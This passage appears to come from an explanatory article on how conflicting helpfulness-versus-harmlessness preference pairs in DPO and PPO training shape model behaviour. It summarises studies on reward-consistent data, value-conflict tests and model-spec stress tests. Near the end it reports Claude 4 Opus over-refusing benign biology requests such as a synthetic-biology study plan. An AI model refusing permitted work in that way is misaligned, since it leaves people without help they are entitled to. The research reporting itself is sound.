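To test this explanation, the researchers wrote new pairs for 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. DPO training raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as preferred, but moved it only part of the way towards opposition when the opposing answers were. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that penalises departures from the starting model, the same pairs had almost no effect until they weakened the penalty.

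The new dataset had about 860 pairs per topic, close to the 1,000 conflict pairs in the worked example, and with DPO this was enough to shift a model substantially. But every pair involved a choice between positions, so the experiment can't show what effect 860 such pairs would have when mixed with 100,000 pairs that involve no such choice. The experiment does show that the training algorithm can matter as much as the labels.

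### Training on consistent and inconsistent pairs

Xu and colleagues tested conflict pairs more directly. They first trained an instruction-following Llama 3 model with DPO on 10,000 safety comparisons. They then trained this harmless model on UltraFeedback, using either all the pairs, only the reward-consistent ones (whose chosen answer scores higher on both traits), or only the inconsistent ones.

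The harmless rate in the table is the share of the model's responses to a set of harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe. The helpful win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to ordinary prompts over those of the original instruction-following model. GPT-4o was told to judge helpfulness regardless of harm.

| Further training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
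| None | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs | 90.96% | 43.35% |

The original model had a harmless rate of 46.73%, so the inconsistent pairs undid all the gains from safety training. The consistent pairs left safety intact and made the model somewhat more helpful, but it still lost to the original more often than it won.

This is what the two-weight model predicts. Consistent pairs raise both weights together and leave the difference between them where safety training had put it. UltraFeedback's labels mostly reward helpfulness, so inconsistent pairs tend to shift the balance towards helpfulness. But the result also fits the idea that consistent pairs leave the trade-off to the prior, which here is the harmless model's earlier training. The two accounts differ only in how many conflict pairs it takes to override that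 prior.

Dataset size complicates the comparison. Keeping only the consistent pairs leaves less training data, and a model changes less when it is trained less. Xu and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the small gain in helpfulness. An earlier version of the study, *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), instead suggested that the filter had removed information about how to be helpful.

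The size of the consistent set probably doesn't explain why the harmless rate didn't fall. With the inconsistent pairs, harmlessness fell about 1.2 points for every point of helpfulness gained. At that rate, the 7.45-point helpfulness gain from the consistent pairs would have come with a drop of about 9 points in harmlessness. A random sample of UltraFeedback with as many pairs as the consistent set would be a better control.

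The way the researchers identified consistent pairs also made the result more likely. They used the harmless model to score harmlessness, so the filter kept the pairs whose chosen answer that model already scored as safer. Training on those pairs would naturally preserve the model's preferences.

### Finding answers that agree

A developer who wants agreement without losing so much data can sample more answers to each prompt. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, a model wrote eight new answers to add to the original two, making ten candidates and 45 possible pairs. Reward models scored every candidate on both traits. The researchers discarded pairs in which neither answer scored higher on both, then kept the remaining pair with the largest gap in helpfulness.

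In one example, three answers to a question about whether siblings should be allowed to marry had these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the genetic risks and the law | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Mentions history, then advises against it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Says no without giving reasons | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The answer that gives no reasons is the safest and the least helpful, so pairing it with either of the other two creates a conflict between safety and helpfulness. The other two don't conflict when paired with each other, because the one with the fuller explanation is both safer and more helpful.

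A few candidate answers are usually enough to find such a pair. The search fails only if ranking the answers by harmlessness gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by helpfulness. If the scores are unrelated, the chance of this is one in two for two answers, one in 24 for four, and less than one in three million for ten. Strongly opposed traits would make failure more likely, but Xu and colleagues found that failures became rarer as they sampled more answers, even with three or four traits.

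Training the harmless model on the resulting pairs gave a harmless rate of 84.4% and a helpful win rate of 71.1%. The harmless rate was 28 points higher than with the original UltraFeedback pairs, and the helpful win rate was about one point lower. A high share of conflict pairs in a dataset can therefore depend more on which two answers the annotators happened to see than on the prompts.

The consistency rule still made the model less helpful in a test on HelpSteer2, where the researchers chose pairs from the same candidates with and without the rule. Helpfulness was 62.9% with the rule and 69.6% without it, while safety was 84.2% with the rule and 70.0% without it. Because both versions drew on the same candidates, dataset size is unlikely to explain most of the difference in helpfulness.

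The researchers also put some conflict back by adding original pairs that broke the rule only slightly, with the amount measured as a percentage of the training data.

| Inconsistent pairs | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| 20% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

This is the most direct evidence on small shares of conflict pairs, and the effect at 5% or 10% was modest. In the two-weight model, a few hundred conflict pairs that all favoured the helpful answer would eventually make it favour that answer in every conflict, but the real model changed far less. Training may have been too short for a minority of pairs to have their full effect, or the model may have learned to accept small risks on ordinary prompts without applying this to the dangerous requests in the safety test. The pairs were also mild conflicts by design,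 so more serious ones might have done more damage.

Resampling still requires a choice between values. When the researchers trained for both traits at once, they picked consistent pairs by a weighted average of the two score gaps. Giving harmlessness 80% of the weight produced a harmless rate of 97.5% and a helpful win rate of 71.1%. Giving helpfulness 80% instead lowered the harmless rate to 93.8% and raised the helpful win rate to 78.8%. Both training sets contained only agreement pairs, but the pairs' score gaps differed, and this was enough to shift the balance.

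Other researchers keep the conflicts and have the developer set the balance explicitly, instead of leaving it to whatever proportions the dataset happens to have. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate update for each trait and combines them using weights that the developer chooses. When the updates conflict, the method looks for a correction that also helps the trait that would otherwise get worse, but limits the correction so that a trait with a low weight can't dominate.

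### How trained models choose when values collide

Tests of finished assistants show what they do when values conflict, whatever the training data contained. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 1,440 questions about dilemmas. Each dilemma involved a conflict between two values from a standard psychological theory, such as security and independence. The researchers compared the answers with the models' responses to a questionnaire about the same values in general terms.

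The models' priorities mostly shifted in the same direction between the questionnaire and the dilemmas. Benevolence and tradition became relatively more important in all ten models, while power and conformity became less important in nine. On average across the values, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the majority direction. We would expect about 6.2 if each had shifted up or down at random, so the models share a pattern, but it isn't overwhelming.

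Instructions had a much stronger effect. The researchers asked the models to argue for one side of a dilemma, for the other side, or for neither. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most when arguing for it, less when neutral, and least when arguing against it. Random ordering would produce that order in about 17 of 100. A fixed pair of weights describes these models poorly because a sentence in the prompt can change which value comes first. Some limits remained, as the models gave less weight to pleasure and more to security and reaching goals under time pressure and high stakes.

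Models can also agree closely without any such instruction. In *Growth First, Care Second*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums on careers, friendship and advice from men and women. They used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option and grouped the values into four families. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, chose between the options. All three favoured benevolence and connection least often, and chose exploration and growth significantly more often.

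This could reflect a shared bias or the dilemmas themselves. People who ask strangers whether to end a friendship may often have good reasons to end it, and a wise adviser would then choose against connection too. We can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the models without comparing their choices with people's choices on the same posts.

The largest of these tests, reported in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), was designed to find disagreement. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs of them, and had AI models write requests for which no answer could fully satisfy both values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its costs. Twelve models from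 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and a classifier scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value.

More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Differences between companies were often consistent. Compared with the others, Claude models tended to express more ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok more emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more efficiency. For other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company differed widely. These numbers don't measure how often assistants disagree in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to be hard and made two thirds of them harder by giving the user a strong opinion.

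### What differences between models can show

The models may disagree because training left these trade-offs open and each model fell back on its prior, or because their developers each collected thousands of conflict pairs and labelled them by different standards. The three models that agreed in ranking connection last may likewise have learned this from similar comparisons, or from the same web text without any comparison having tested it. The stress-test researchers list pretraining data, alignment data and written specifications as possible causes of the differences between models.

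Comparisons within one company are more informative because they hold the written rules constant. Five OpenAI models disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, though the company intended all five to follow the same Model Spec. Three AI judges then checked the answers against the April 2025 version of that document. All five models broke the rules or came close to it on 1.1% of requests in a random sample of the full set, and on 5.1% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

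Reading these cases, the researchers found that some rules contradicted each other. The Model Spec required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving out dangerous information, so a model could break a rule however it responded to a request with both research and harmful uses. In other cases, all five models followed the rules but gave answers of very different quality. When someone asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

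An annotator who labels comparisons using rules like these has to settle the contradictions alone, and another annotator may settle them differently. The data would then contain many conflict pairs, but their labels would be split almost evenly. In the two-weight model, an even split gives a difference of zero, and adding more pairs only makes that estimate more precise. A model could therefore show no clear preference even when trained on many conflict pairs, because it had accurately learned the annotators' disagreement.

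Some differences between models' answers have nothing to do with preference data. Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The researchers attribute this mainly to a separate classifier that Anthropic added to Opus to block dangerous biological information. Someone who saw only the answers could easily have mistaken the classifier's effect for a difference in the values the two models had learned.
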